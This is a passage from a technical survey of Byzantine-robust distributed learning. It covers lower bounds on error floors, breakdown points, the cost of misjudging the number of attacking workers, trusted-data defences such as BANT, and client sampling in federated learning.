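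The same paper tests a simple undetectable attack called mimic, in which every Byzantine worker copies one honest worker throughout training. The test used handwritten digits and 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. When the honest workers had similar data, Krum and the two medians reached 90–93% accuracy. When each honest worker held only a few of the digits, Krum fell to 37%, the coordinate-wise median to 64% and the geometric median to 79%.

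The plain average still reached 93% under the mimic attack, since extra copies of one honest worker shift it only a little. The attack therefore shows that undetectable messages can do great damage, but not that the damage is unavoidable. Proving that it is unavoidable requires attackers whose invented data conflict with the honest workers' data.

### Two honest sets that fit the same messages

The proof needs only one parameter and quadratic losses. Let $f$ workers have the loss $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$, minimized at $z$, and let the other $n-f$ workers have the loss $\frac12\theta^2$, minimized at 0. Every worker follows the protocol for its own loss, and two explanations fit whatever the server receives.

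The workers at $z$ may be honest, along with $n-2f$ of the workers at 0, while the remaining $f$ workers at 0 are Byzantine. The best model is then the average of the honest minima, $fz/(n-f)$. Alternatively, all the workers at 0 may be honest and the workers at $z$ Byzantine, in which case the best model is 0.

The server has the same information in both cases, so it outputs the same model $\hat\theta$. Both honest losses have curvature 1, so the length of the honest gradient at $\hat\theta$ is the distance from $\hat\theta$ to the best model. The two best models are $fz/(n-f)$ apart, and $\hat\theta$ is at least half that distance from one of them. In at least one case, therefore,

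$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac14\left(\frac{fz}{n-f}\right)^2 .$$

The constant $G$ limits how large $z$ can be. If the workers at $z$ are honest, the variance of the honest gradients is $f(n-2f)z^2/(n-f)^2$ at every model. Setting this equal to $G^2$ turns the bound into

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{f\,G^2}{4(n-2f)} .$$

In the running example, with $G^2=1$, the minority's minimum is at $z\approx2.31$, and the best model is 0.58 in one case and 0 in the other. An output of 0.29 leaves a squared gradient of 1/12 in both cases, and any other output leaves a larger one in at least one case. Robust gradient descent with the trimmed mean guarantees a squared gradient of at most 1/3.

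This argument places almost no restrictions on the algorithm. It may run forever, store everything and be given $n$, $f$ and $G$ in advance. It may also treat workers differently according to their identities, because its guarantee has to cover both honest sets. Random choices do not help either, because for any distribution of outputs, the expected squared distances to the two best models average at least a quarter of the squared gap between them. The losses are also very simple, so the floor does not come from the difficulty of training neural networks.

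### The missing factor of four

When the honest workers are all at 0, they agree completely, so the construction uses only half of the disagreement that $G$ permits. A symmetric version uses all of it by giving $f$ workers their minimum at $z$, another $f$ at $-z$, and the remaining $n-2f$ at 0. The honest workers are those at 0 together with one of the two outer groups, and the server cannot determine which.

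The best models are now $fz/(n-f)$ and $-fz/(n-f)$. The variance of the honest gradients is the same as before, but the gap between the best models has doubled, so the bound rises fourfold:

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{f\,G^2}{n-2f} = \frac{f}{h-f}\,G^2 .$$

In the running example this is 1/3, exactly what robust gradient descent with the trimmed mean guarantees. So when $B=0$, no algorithm can improve on that guarantee, even by a constant factor.

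The best output in the symmetric version is 0, midway between the two outer groups. Bareilles and colleagues use nearly the same arrangement against MultiKrum, but with one outer group slightly closer to 0 than the other. MultiKrum keeps the closer group and discards the other. If the discarded group was the honest one, the output is on the wrong side of 0 and the error is twice as large as necessary. MultiKrum's coefficient is therefore at least $4f/(h-f)$ when $n>3f$.

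Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound for $B=0$. For every algorithm, there are strongly convex honest losses on which the expected squared gradient stays above a constant times $(f/n)\,G^2$, however many gradients the workers compute. At small Byzantine fractions, $f/n$ and $f/(h-f)$ are nearly the same, but $f/(h-f)$ grows much faster as the fraction approaches one half. With nine Byzantine workers out of twenty, $f/n$ is 0.45 and $f/(h-f)$ is 4.5, so a bound in terms of $f/n$ does not capture the steep rise of the floor in that range.

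### Why the breakdown point depends on B

Allouah and colleagues extended the lower bound to positive $B$ in *Robust Distributed Learning*. They prove that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if

$$\frac fn < \frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

and that below this breakdown point the squared gradient is, in the worst case, at least

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f\,G^2}{n-(2+B^2)f} .$$

Since $n=h+f$, the condition on $f/n$ is the same as $h>(1+B^2)f$, and the denominator is $h-(1+B^2)f$. With $B=0$ the honest workers only have to outnumber the Byzantine ones, but there must be more than twice as many with $B^2=1$ and more than four times as many with $B^2=3$.

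The factor $1+B^2$ limits how few honest workers can hold all the information in the honest gradient. Suppose that $G=0$ and that only $m$ of the $h$ honest workers have a non-zero gradient, which is the same for all $m$. The variance of the honest gradients is then $h/m-1$ times the squared average gradient, so the dissimilarity condition holds if $h/m\le 1+B^2$. This means $m$ can be as small as $h/(1+B^2)$. An algorithm can succeed only if these $m$ workers outnumber the attackers, which requires $h/(1+B^2)>f$.

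The running example reaches this limit at $B^2=3$. Suppose the parameter is the model's weight for a rare symptom that only four of the sixteen honest hospitals have ever seen. The weight never affects the other twelve hospitals' predictions, so their losses are flat and their gradients are always 0. The losses of the four informed hospitals have their minimum at $z$, and four Byzantine workers behave as if theirs were at $-z$. The variance of the honest gradients is three times the squared average gradient at every model, so $G=0$ and $B^2=3$, whatever $z$ is.

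The server sees four workers who favour $z$, four who favour $-z$ and twelve with no preference. Either group of four could be the attackers, and any output is at least $|z|$ away from the best model in one of those two cases. The attackers can make $z$ as large as they like, so the error has no limit. This result depends on the tie, since a fifth informed honest worker would give the honest side a majority.

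### Why the floor grows before the breakdown point

Below the breakdown point, the worst case lies between the two constructions. The two outer groups have curvature $\alpha$ and minima at $z$ and $-z$, and the $n-2f$ workers in the middle have a smaller curvature $c$. The flatter the middle group is, the further the informed minority can pull the best model from 0. $B$ limits how much the curvatures may differ, and $G$ limits how far apart the minima may be.

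The size of the floor follows from what happens at $\theta=0$, halfway between the two possible best models. The honest workers in the middle group have gradient 0 there, and the other $f$ honest workers all have the same non-zero gradient. These are the zeros and ones that gave the limit on κ, apart from scale, so the squared honest gradient $x$ is exactly $f/(h-f)$ times the variance. The dissimilarity condition allows a variance of up to $G^2+B^2x$. If the losses use all of it,

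$$x=\frac{f}{h-f}\,\big(G^2+B^2x\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{f\,G^2}{h-(1+B^2)f} .$$

The unknown $x$ is on both sides because a larger honest gradient permits more variance, and more variance permits a larger honest gradient. In the running example with $G^2=1$ and $B^2=2$, the constant part of the variance adds 1/3 to $x$. That permits extra variance of 2/3, which adds another 2/9, and so on, for a total of 1. With $B^2=3$, every round adds another 1/3, so the sum grows without bound.

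The condition also has to hold at every other model, which ties the curvatures to each other. The values in Allouah and colleagues' proof achieve this:

$$\alpha=(1+B^2)\,\mu, \qquad c=\Big(1-\frac{f}{h-f}B^2\Big)\mu ,$$

where $\mu$ is the curvature of the honest loss. As $B^2$ approaches the limit, $c$ falls to zero, the middle group becomes flat and the two best models move apart without limit. In their version, the third group has its minimum at 0 instead of $-z$, which is where their factor of 1/4 comes from. The symmetric version satisfies the same conditions and removes that factor.

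The table gives the symmetric worst case for the running example, with $\mu=1$ and $G^2=1$.

| B² | Curvature of the middle 12 | Curvature of each outer group of 4 | The two best models | Lowest squared gradient any algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ±0.58 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2 | ±0.71 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 3 | ±1 | 1 |
| 2.9 | 0.03 | 3.9 | ±3.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | any distance apart | no limit |

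In every row, the last column equals the floor of robust gradient descent with the trimmed mean. For $B^2=2$, the honest losses are the same as those on which the trimmed mean ended with a squared gradient of 1, but shifted by 1 along the axis. No algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below 1 in this case, so that result does not show a weakness of the trimmed mean.

In the worst case, the honest loss in this construction is also at least $x/(2\mu)$ above its minimum, which matches the floor that robust gradient descent guarantees under the PL condition.

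Near the breakdown point, a single worker can make a large difference. With $B^2=3$ and four Byzantine workers, there is no guarantee with sixteen honest workers. The floor is 4 with seventeen honest workers, 1 with twenty and 1/4 with thirty-two.

### Bounds for every algorithm and bounds for the worst rule

Some lower bounds in this field look similar but differ in who chooses the aggregation rule. In the theorems above, the designer chooses the whole algorithm, including the aggregation rule, and then an adversary chooses the losses and the honest set. Shi and colleagues also let the adversary choose the aggregation rule, from all the rules with a given coefficient κ. The designer chooses only how workers compute their messages and what the server does with the aggregates.

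For $B=0$, they prove that the plain norm of the honest gradient then stays above a constant times $\sqrt\kappa\,G$. Their proof constructs two problems with different best models, and a rule that returns the same aggregates for both while keeping its errors within the limit set by κ. However the server uses these aggregates, it ends at the same model in both problems, and that model is wrong for at least one of them.

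Ruan and colleagues' bound for positive $B$, of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, is also of this kind. Their artificial rule faces two honest workers whose gradients are $(\mu+\delta)\theta+\epsilon$ and $(\mu-\delta)\theta-\epsilon$, and it always outputs the average minus $\sqrt\kappa$ times $\delta\theta+\epsilon$, which is half the difference between the two gradients. Gradient descent then settles where

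$$\theta=\frac{\sqrt\kappa\,\epsilon}{\mu-\sqrt\kappa\,\delta} .$$

The values of δ and ε in the proof are too small to prove the theorem near the breakdown point. With those values, the squared gradient stays below $14\kappa G^2$ as $\kappa B^2$ approaches 1, while the theorem's expression grows without limit. The theorem is still correct, because $\delta=\sqrt\kappa B^2\mu$ and $\epsilon=G\sqrt{1-\kappa B^2}$ satisfy the dissimilarity condition and give exactly $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$.

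This construction has no Byzantine workers, so the rule has to be accurate for only one honest set. The result therefore does not directly show how the number of attackers affects the error floor.

The upper bound for a particular algorithm can be far higher than the lower bound for all algorithms. With four Byzantine workers among 1,000 and $B=0$, the lower bound is $4G^2/992$, or about $0.004\,G^2$. The coordinate-wise median has a coefficient of 499/497 in this case, by the same argument that gave 9/7 for twenty workers. An upper bound based on that coefficient is therefore of order $G^2$, about 250 times the lower bound.

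For the median, this higher bound reflects a real failure. Suppose 497 honest workers have their minimum at $z$, 499 have theirs at 0, and the four Byzantine workers copy the 497. The median then follows this majority of 501 to $z$, although the best honest model is close to $z/2$. At $z$, the squared honest gradient is 499/497 times $G^2$. Given the same messages, the trimmed mean stops about $0.002z$ from the best honest model.

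If a lower bound on the error holds for every algorithm, no new defence that relies only on the assumptions about $G$, $B$, $h$ and $f$ can guarantee a smaller error. An algorithm may still do better on a particular data set, or under stronger assumptions about how the honest workers' data relate. The bound also gives no reason to avoid the median, because it concerns only the best possible algorithm.

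A bound for the worst rule shows only that no better guarantee can follow from κ alone. The designer can still choose a better rule, or prove more about a particular rule than its κ implies.

### How close known algorithms come

Allouah and colleagues' guarantee does not extend to the breakdown point, because their coefficients $\kappa$ are too large for the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ to hold all the way up to it. In the running example, the published coefficient for the trimmed mean after nearest neighbour mixing allows $B^2$ up to 0.14, while the true limit is 3.

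Newer results on MultiKrum do not close this gap. MultiKrum's coefficient $\kappa$ is at least $4f/(h-f)$ when $n>3f$, so a guarantee based on $\kappa B^2<1$ requires $h>(1+4B^2)f$. In the running example, $B^2$ must be below 0.75.

With the trimmed mean's exact coefficient, $\kappa=f/(h-f)$, the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ becomes $h>(1+B^2)f$, which is the breakdown point. When workers compute exact gradients, robust gradient descent with the trimmed mean therefore tolerates as many Byzantine workers as any algorithm can.

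Gradient noise reopens the gap, because Ruan and colleagues' theorem for local momentum requires $\kappa B^2<1/56$. They note that a constant step size and a different momentum setting relax this to 1/28. Even with the best possible rule, that means

$$h>(1+28B^2)\,f .$$

With four Byzantine workers and $B^2=1$, the theorem applies only with more than 116 honest workers, while the breakdown point is eight honest workers. Karimireddy and colleagues' result for momentum with $G=0$ has a similar constant, 60, in its condition on $B^2$.

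Without momentum, the guarantee holds almost up to the breakdown point, but the floor still depends on gradient noise. Larger batches reduce that noise, so using enough gradients per step brings the floor arbitrarily close to the lowest one. Existing proofs do not show whether momentum with small batches can do the same when $h$ is between $(1+B^2)f$ and $(1+28B^2)f$.

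## What if the number of honest workers is unknown, or they are a minority?

The lower bounds in the previous section hold even if the server knows how many workers are Byzantine. In practice, the server usually has to guess this number. If the guess $\hat f$ is too low, attackers may control the model, and if it is too high, the error floor rises. Even a correct guess doesn't help if half or more of the workers are Byzantine.

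### Which rules need a guess

The trimmed mean needs $\hat f$ because it discards the $\hat f$ smallest and the $\hat f$ largest values. Krum and nearest neighbour mixing need it because they use each vector's $n-\hat f$ nearest neighbours. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median do not use $\hat f$.

The drawback of the medians is a higher error. With twenty workers, the median is the average of the two middle values, which is also what the trimmed mean outputs for $\hat f=9$. Taking the median therefore amounts to preparing for nine attackers, the most that any rule can tolerate, however few attackers there are.

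### Guessing too low

A trimmed mean set to tolerate three Byzantine workers can have unbounded error when there are four. Suppose the sixteen honest workers send 0 and the four Byzantine workers send $M$. The rule discards three copies of $M$ and three zeros, and the remaining fourteen values average $M/14$. The honest workers agree, so any finite κ would require an output of 0, but the attackers can make the output as large as they like by increasing $M$.

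Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use this example to prove that robustness against $\hat f$ attackers need not extend to any larger number. They also apply it to training, where every honest worker has the same simple loss, $\theta^2/2$. The Byzantine workers send ever larger values, and the model moves away from the minimum without limit at any constant step size.

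Krum can fail in a less obvious way. With $\hat f=2$, a vector's score is the sum of its squared distances to the eighteen nearest vectors, counting itself. Suppose the 16 honest workers send 0, one Byzantine worker sends $M$ and the other three send $9M$. An honest vector scores $M^2+81M^2=82M^2$. The vector $M$ scores $16M^2+64M^2=80M^2$, so Krum outputs $M$.

Nearest neighbour mixing can worsen even a rule that needs no guess, such as the median. With $\hat f=3$, it averages seventeen vectors at a time, but only sixteen are honest, so every average includes at least one Byzantine vector. If the honest workers send 0 and the attackers send $M$, all sixteen honest vectors become $M/17$, and the median outputs $M/17$ instead of the 0 it would output without mixing.

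### Guessing too high

A guess that is too high keeps the error bounded but makes it larger. Chen and colleagues prove that if a rule is robust against $\hat f$ attackers and only $f\le\hat f$ are present, its coefficient is still at least

$$\kappa \;\ge\; \frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f} = \frac{\hat f}{h-\hat f}.$$

The proof again uses zeros and ones. Let $\hat f=6$, with fourteen workers sending 0 and six sending 1. The honest workers might be exactly the fourteen who sent 0, and since they agree, the rule has to output 0. But if only four workers are Byzantine, and all four sent 0, the honest workers are the other ten who sent 0 and the six who sent 1. Their average is 6/16 and their variance is $\frac{6}{16}\cdot\frac{10}{16}$, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.6.

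The trimmed mean reaches this limit, by the same argument that gave its exact coefficient when the guess was correct. With $\hat f=6$ and four attackers, its output is at most the average of the ten largest honest numbers, which gives a coefficient of 0.6. Chen and colleagues used the looser published coefficient for the trimmed mean, which does not match the limit. They proved instead that nearest neighbour mixing followed by Krum stays within a factor of 84 of the limit.

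The table gives the trimmed mean's exact coefficient for twenty workers.

| Prepared for f̂ | No attackers | 2 attackers | 4 attackers | 6 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.13 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | unbounded |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 9 (the median) | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.80 |

The coefficient carries over to training. For any rule that is robust against $\hat f$ attackers, Chen and colleagues construct honest losses on which the squared honest gradient settles at or above

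$$\frac{\hat f\,G^2}{n-f-\hat f}$$

for every constant step size at which the model moves at all. In their construction, $\hat f$ workers have their minimum at −1 and all the others have theirs at 0. The Byzantine workers behave exactly like honest workers with a minimum at 0, and the rule has to follow the majority. Under the PL condition, the loss ends at least this amount divided by $2\mu$ above its minimum.

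Their upper bound for the same algorithm, in which workers may take several gradient steps between messages, has a floor of $90\kappa G^2$. When workers send one exact gradient per message, robust gradient descent has a floor of $\kappa G^2$, so the trimmed mean matches the lower bound exactly. With $G^2=1$ and four attackers, preparing for six instead of four raises the floor from 0.33 to 0.60, and preparing for nine raises it to 1.29.

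These bounds assume that $B=0$. A positive $B$ raises the floor to $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, so a high guess raises the floor more than it does when $B=0$. With $B^2=1$, the floor is 0.5 for $\hat f=4$ and 1.5 for $\hat f=6$. For $\hat f=9$, $\kappa B^2$ exceeds 1 and there is no guarantee, even though the number of attackers is well within what the rule can tolerate.

### The cost when everyone is honest

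With no attackers, the limit becomes $\hat f/(n-\hat f)$. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that a rule's worst-case error in this case grows with the number of attackers it can tolerate, and that the same holds for the convergence of gradient descent, with tight lower bounds.

When all 1,000 workers are honest, a trimmed mean that prepares for four attackers has a coefficient of 0.004, while the median has a coefficient of 0.996. As the number of workers grows, the trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks if it still prepares for four attackers, but the median's approaches 1.

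Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of wrong guess by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with sixteen workers and the trimmed mean. The attackers sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy in percent, and random guessing achieves 10%.

| Prepared for f̂ | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | 4 attackers, very different data | 4 attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
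| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Guessing one attacker too few reduced accuracy by about 43 to 50 percentage points, while guessing three too many reduced it by about 2 points with similar data and 11 with very different data. The loss from guessing too many grew with the differences between workers, as the factor $G^2$ in the bound implies.

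Surprisingly, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none when workers had very different data and $\hat f=4$. A likely reason is that the attackers' random noise was extreme in most coordinates, so it made up about half of the eight values the rule discards. The rule then discarded only about four honest values per coordinate, instead of the eight it discarded when every worker was honest. Attackers who chose their values more carefully would not have helped in this way.

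### Adjusting the guess

If honest workers always answer on time, a worker that sends nothing must be faulty, so the server can safely lower its guess during training. The algorithm in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) removes such a worker and reduces both $n$ and $f$ by one, but it does not remove attackers that send plausible vectors. In the running example, removing one silent attacker lowers the trimmed mean's coefficient from 1/3 to 3/13, or 0.23.

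In principle, a server that knows $G$ does not need to know $f$. Suppose $B=0$ and the server finds the largest group of workers whose gradients have a variance of at most $G^2$, then outputs that group's average. The honest workers form such a group, so the largest one has at least $h$ members. It therefore leaves out at most $f$ honest workers and includes at most $f$ attackers.

Removing $f$ of $h$ vectors with variance $G^2$ moves their average by at most $G\sqrt{f/(h-f)}$. That bounds the effect of the honest workers the group leaves out, and the same bound covers the attackers it includes. The squared error is at most

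$$\frac{4f}{h-f}\,G^2 ,$$

four times the lowest floor any algorithm can guarantee. If nobody is Byzantine, the group contains everyone and the error is zero.

This rule avoids the penalty for preparing for attackers because its error is measured against $G$, which is fixed in advance. The definition of κ instead uses the actual variance of the honest vectors, so a rule that satisfies it must output 0 whenever $n-\hat f$ workers send 0. However, the search is impractical for large systems. Twenty workers can form 431,910 groups that contain more than half of them, and the number roughly doubles with each additional worker. In most applications, $G$ is also as hard to know as $f$.

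### When half or more of the workers are Byzantine

Suppose ten workers have the loss $\frac12\theta^2$ and the other ten have $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$, and everyone follows the protocol. Either group of ten could be the honest one, so by the argument of the previous section any output is at least $|z|/2$ from the best model in one of the two cases. Nothing limits $z$ here, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

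Liu, Gupta and Vaidya use this argument to prove that no deterministic algorithm can be resilient when $f\ge n/2$. As with the error floor, letting the algorithm make random choices doesn't help. The honest workers in this example have identical losses, so $G$ and $B$ are both zero, and similar data therefore cannot compensate for the lack of an honest majority. With an honest majority and $G=B=0$, the trimmed mean would recover the honest gradient exactly.

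The argument holds only if the server must commit to one model and has no information of its own. Changing either condition makes a guarantee possible again.

### Returning a short list of models

In the example with two groups of ten, if the server could return both 0 and $z$, one of them would certainly be right. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) developed this idea into a general theory in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. Their goal, called list-decodable learning, is to return a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate.

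The list of candidate answers can be short because few groups of workers can pass for the honest set. Such a group needs about $h$ members who agree as closely as honest workers do, and $n$ workers can form at most $n/h$ separate groups of that size. Attackers who stay close to the honest workers can shift the answer only a little, while those who move far away form groups of their own, which a learner can separate from the honest one.

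Charikar and colleagues prove a precise version for a learner that holds all $n$ loss functions, which must be strongly convex with curvature at least μ. For any $\epsilon\le\frac12$, the list has at most $n/((1-\epsilon)h)$ models, and the distance from the closest one to the best model is at most of order

$$\frac{S}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\epsilon h}\,\log\frac{2n}{h}} .$$

Here $S^2$ is the variance of the honest gradients along the single direction in which they vary most, at the model where that variance is largest. $G^2$ is the total variance over all directions, so $S^2$ can be much smaller. If the gradients of many honest workers vary equally in 100 directions, $S^2$ is $G^2/100$.

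With five honest workers among twenty, $\epsilon=0.1$ gives a list of at most four models, while $\epsilon=0.5$ allows up to eight and makes the error bound about 2.2 times smaller. Charikar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that grows only as $\sqrt{\log(n/h)}$. They leave open how fast the error has to grow as the honest fraction shrinks.

Their algorithm first gives every loss function its own model and minimises the total loss while keeping the models inside a small ellipsoid. Dishonest loss functions can influence the honest ones only by changing the shape of the ellipsoid. The algorithm detects and removes those that change it substantially. It then groups the remaining models and repeats the procedure within each group.

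Someone still has to choose a model from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect that on the order of $\log m$ trustworthy data points are enough to choose among $m$ candidates. They call learning from a small amount of verified data and a large amount of untrusted data the semi-verified model. Conversely, a method that needs $k$ verified points can also produce a list. The learner draws about $(n/h)^k$ random sets of $k$ untrusted points, at least one of which is likely to be entirely honest, and runs the method once on each set.

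### Keeping trusted data at the server

Several methods keep a small trusted dataset at the server and use it at every step. Zeno (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) scores each worker's gradient by how much it would reduce the loss on such data. It leaves out the workers with the lowest scores and averages the rest, so the server still has to guess how many workers are Byzantine.

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, found an error in Zeno's proof. Zeno draws a new validation sample at each step and uses it to choose which gradients to use. The proof treats the loss on that sample as an unbiased estimate of the true loss at the new model. But the new model depends on the sample, so the estimate is biased.

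Their own method, BANT, uses one fixed trial dataset. If $\hat{\mathcal L}$ is the loss on it, worker $i$ gets the score

$$\max\big\{\hat{\mathcal L}(\theta_t)-\hat{\mathcal L}(\theta_t-\gamma g_i),\;0\big\}.$$

The server divides the scores by their sum and averages them over time to obtain weights, so an honest worker with one unlucky batch keeps some of its influence. The server also ignores any gradient that would currently increase the trial loss. BANT does not need the value of $f$. Its theorem requires only one honest worker at each step, and the honest workers may change from step to step.

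The theorem covers convex trial losses. Let $G_{\max}^2$ bound the squared distance of every honest gradient from the average, apart from a small part that may grow with the average gradient. Without constants, the optimisation term is $n/(\beta h)$ times the usual one, where β is the weight of the newest scores, so a small honest minority slows training. The floor is

$$3\,G_{\max}^2 + 4\,\zeta(N),$$

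where $\zeta(N)$ is the error from having only $N$ trial examples and shrinks roughly as $1/N$.

The AutoBANT variant extends the guarantee to non-convex losses and avoids the slowdown. At each step, the server searches for the weighted average of the received gradients that reduces the trial loss most. The equal-weight average of the honest gradients is one candidate, so the chosen step lowers the trial loss at least as much as that average would, up to the accuracy of the search. The noise term shrinks as $1/h$, and the floor is $3G_{\max}^2+2\zeta(N)$ plus an error from the search.

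Neither floor contains $f/h$, so adding honest workers does not lower either one. In the running example $G_{\max}^2=1$, so the floor is at least 3. With twenty workers, the trimmed mean with a correct guess has a lower floor for up to eight attackers and a higher one, 4.5, for nine. The trusted-data guarantee is therefore mainly useful when the honest workers have a bare majority or no majority.

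A server could also ignore the workers and train on the trial data alone. If the trial data come from the same distribution as one honest worker's data, and the differences between workers have no growing part, then the squared honest gradient at a minimum of the trial loss is at most $2G_{\max}^2+2\zeta(N)$. This is no higher than the floor of either theorem. The theorems show that attackers cannot do lasting damage, but not that the workers' gradients improve the final model.

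Experiments suggest that these methods can work against large Byzantine majorities. Molodtsov and colleagues trained a network to detect heart abnormalities from electrocardiograms held by five hospitals, with 100 trial examples from a public dataset. In one test, 80% of the hospitals were Byzantine and sent the honest average multiplied by −0.5. On atrial fibrillation, measured by F1 score (where 1 is perfect), BANT scored 0.68 and AutoBANT 0.69. SimBANT, which weights workers by how closely their updated models' predictions match the server's, scored 0.78. None of the nine other methods scored above 0.13.

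AutoBANT has a stronger theorem than BANT but did much worse when 60% of the hospitals trained on false labels, with an F1 score of 0.28 compared with 0.78.

Untrusted workers provably improve the result when all honest data come from one distribution. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that attackers who shift the average far in some direction also increase the spread of the received vectors in that direction. The server removes suspicious vectors and finds the few directions in which the rest still vary most. It estimates the gradient in those directions from its own data and averages the workers' vectors in all others. The number of directions that need trusted data is of order $n/h$, however many parameters the model has.

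Let each worker hold $s$ examples and the server $N$, and let $\sigma_1^2$ bound the variance of one example's gradient in any single direction. If the attackers control a random set of workers, the error of the estimated gradient is at most of order

$$\sigma_1\sqrt{\frac nh}\left(\frac1{\sqrt N}+\frac1{\sqrt s}\right).$$

If the attackers can choose which workers to corrupt after seeing the honest gradients, $s$ becomes $sh/n$. Liu, Huang and colleagues prove lower bounds that match both results up to constants. According to their comparison, Zeno's error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$ for a model with $d$ parameters.

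If a fifth of the workers are honest, with $N=100$, $s=1{,}000$ and $\sigma_1=1$, the squared error is about 0.09, leaving out constants. For a model with 1,000 parameters, using only the server's data would give a squared error of up to 10.

This gain requires at least on the order of $dn/h$ workers, which is 5,000 here and far more for a neural network. It also requires that the attackers not know the server's dataset. Even then, adding workers at the same honest fraction does not reduce the error further, because the bound depends only on how many examples each worker and the server hold.

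## What if each update uses only some of the workers?

An update can use mostly dishonest workers even when most workers overall are honest. In federated learning, a server may train a model on millions of phones but contact only a few hundred at a time, and each phone usually takes several training steps before it replies. In other systems, faulty machines recover while healthy ones break, or there is no server at all. In these settings, the number of honest workers $h$, the constant $G$ and the error floor no longer have their earlier meaning.

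### Sampling clients

Suppose 20 of 100 clients (the usual word for workers in federated learning) are Byzantine, and the server samples ten clients at random in each round. On average two of the ten are Byzantine. The chance that at least five are is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{10-k}\Big/\binom{100}{10}\approx 2.5\% .$$

No aggregation rule can guarantee anything in a round where honest clients are not a majority of the sample. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 92%, and one is enough for the attackers to move the model as far as they like. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that the classical guarantees for rules such as Krum assume a fixed or bounded number of active and Byzantine workers in every round.

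The simplest remedy is a larger sample. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive how large it has to be. The server samples $\hat n$ clients and uses a rule that tolerates $\hat f<\hat n/2$ attackers. If $q=f/n$ is the Byzantine fraction among all clients, then with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ a suitable $\hat f$ holds in all $T$ rounds, provided that

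$$\hat n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(4T/\epsilon)}{D}+3, \qquad D=\frac12\ln\frac{1}{4q(1-q)} .$$

For $q=0.2$, $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the formula, rounded as in their lemma, gives a sample of 50 clients. The formula does not depend on $n$, so 50 clients are enough even if there are a million in total. Ten times as many rounds require only about ten more clients per round. With 100 clients in total, the formula gives a larger sample than necessary, since a direct calculation shows that 23 are enough.

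However, a sample that is just large enough has a high error floor. With $B=0$ and exact gradients, the trimmed mean's floor is $\kappa G^2$, where $\kappa=\hat f/(\hat n-2\hat f)$ in a sample. For the same 100 clients, the table gives the smallest $\hat f$ that holds in all 100 rounds with 99% probability.

| Clients sampled | Attackers to prepare for | Trimmed mean's κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | no value works | no guarantee |
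| 23 | 11 | 11 |
| 30 | 13 | 3.25 |
| 50 | 17 | 1.06 |
| 75 | 20 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.33 |

Sampling half the clients therefore triples the guaranteed floor. The guarantee now depends on $\hat n-\hat f=33$ honest clients, the fewest expected in any round, instead of all 80. In an average round only ten of the fifty sampled clients are Byzantine, but the coefficient is still $17/(40-17)=0.74$, more than twice 0.33, because the server must tolerate 17 attackers in every round.

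For clients that take one gradient step per round, the bound of Allouah and colleagues is, without constants,

$$\frac{\Delta_0}{\gamma T}+\frac{\gamma L}{\hat n}\left(\sigma^2+\Big(1-\frac{\hat n-\hat f}{n-f}\Big)G^2\right)+\kappa\,(\sigma^2+G^2).$$

The $G^2$ in the middle term is new. The average of the sampled honest clients differs from the average of all honest clients in a different direction each round, so the difference acts like gradient noise and its effect shrinks with the step size. The difference disappears when every client takes part. The last term is the floor, which still contains $\sigma^2$ because the algorithm uses no momentum. The paper argues that momentum is impractical when the server reaches each client only a few times during training.

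The constants in the theorem are large. The floor is $165\,\kappa(\sigma^2+6G^2)$, which becomes $990\,\kappa G^2$ without noise, compared with $\kappa G^2$ for robust gradient descent with all workers.

Allouah and colleagues also show that the benefit of larger samples levels off. With 1,000 clients, a fifth of them Byzantine, and 500 rounds, sampling about 20% of the clients gives an "order-optimal" floor. Their formulas then give $\hat n=186$ and $\hat f=65$, for which the trimmed mean's κ is 1.16. With full participation, κ would be 1/3, so the floor could still fall by a factor of 3.5.

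In one experiment, 150 clients trained a classifier of handwritten characters for 500 rounds, and 30 of them were Byzantine. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the formula gives a minimum sample of 57 clients.

### Surviving a bad round

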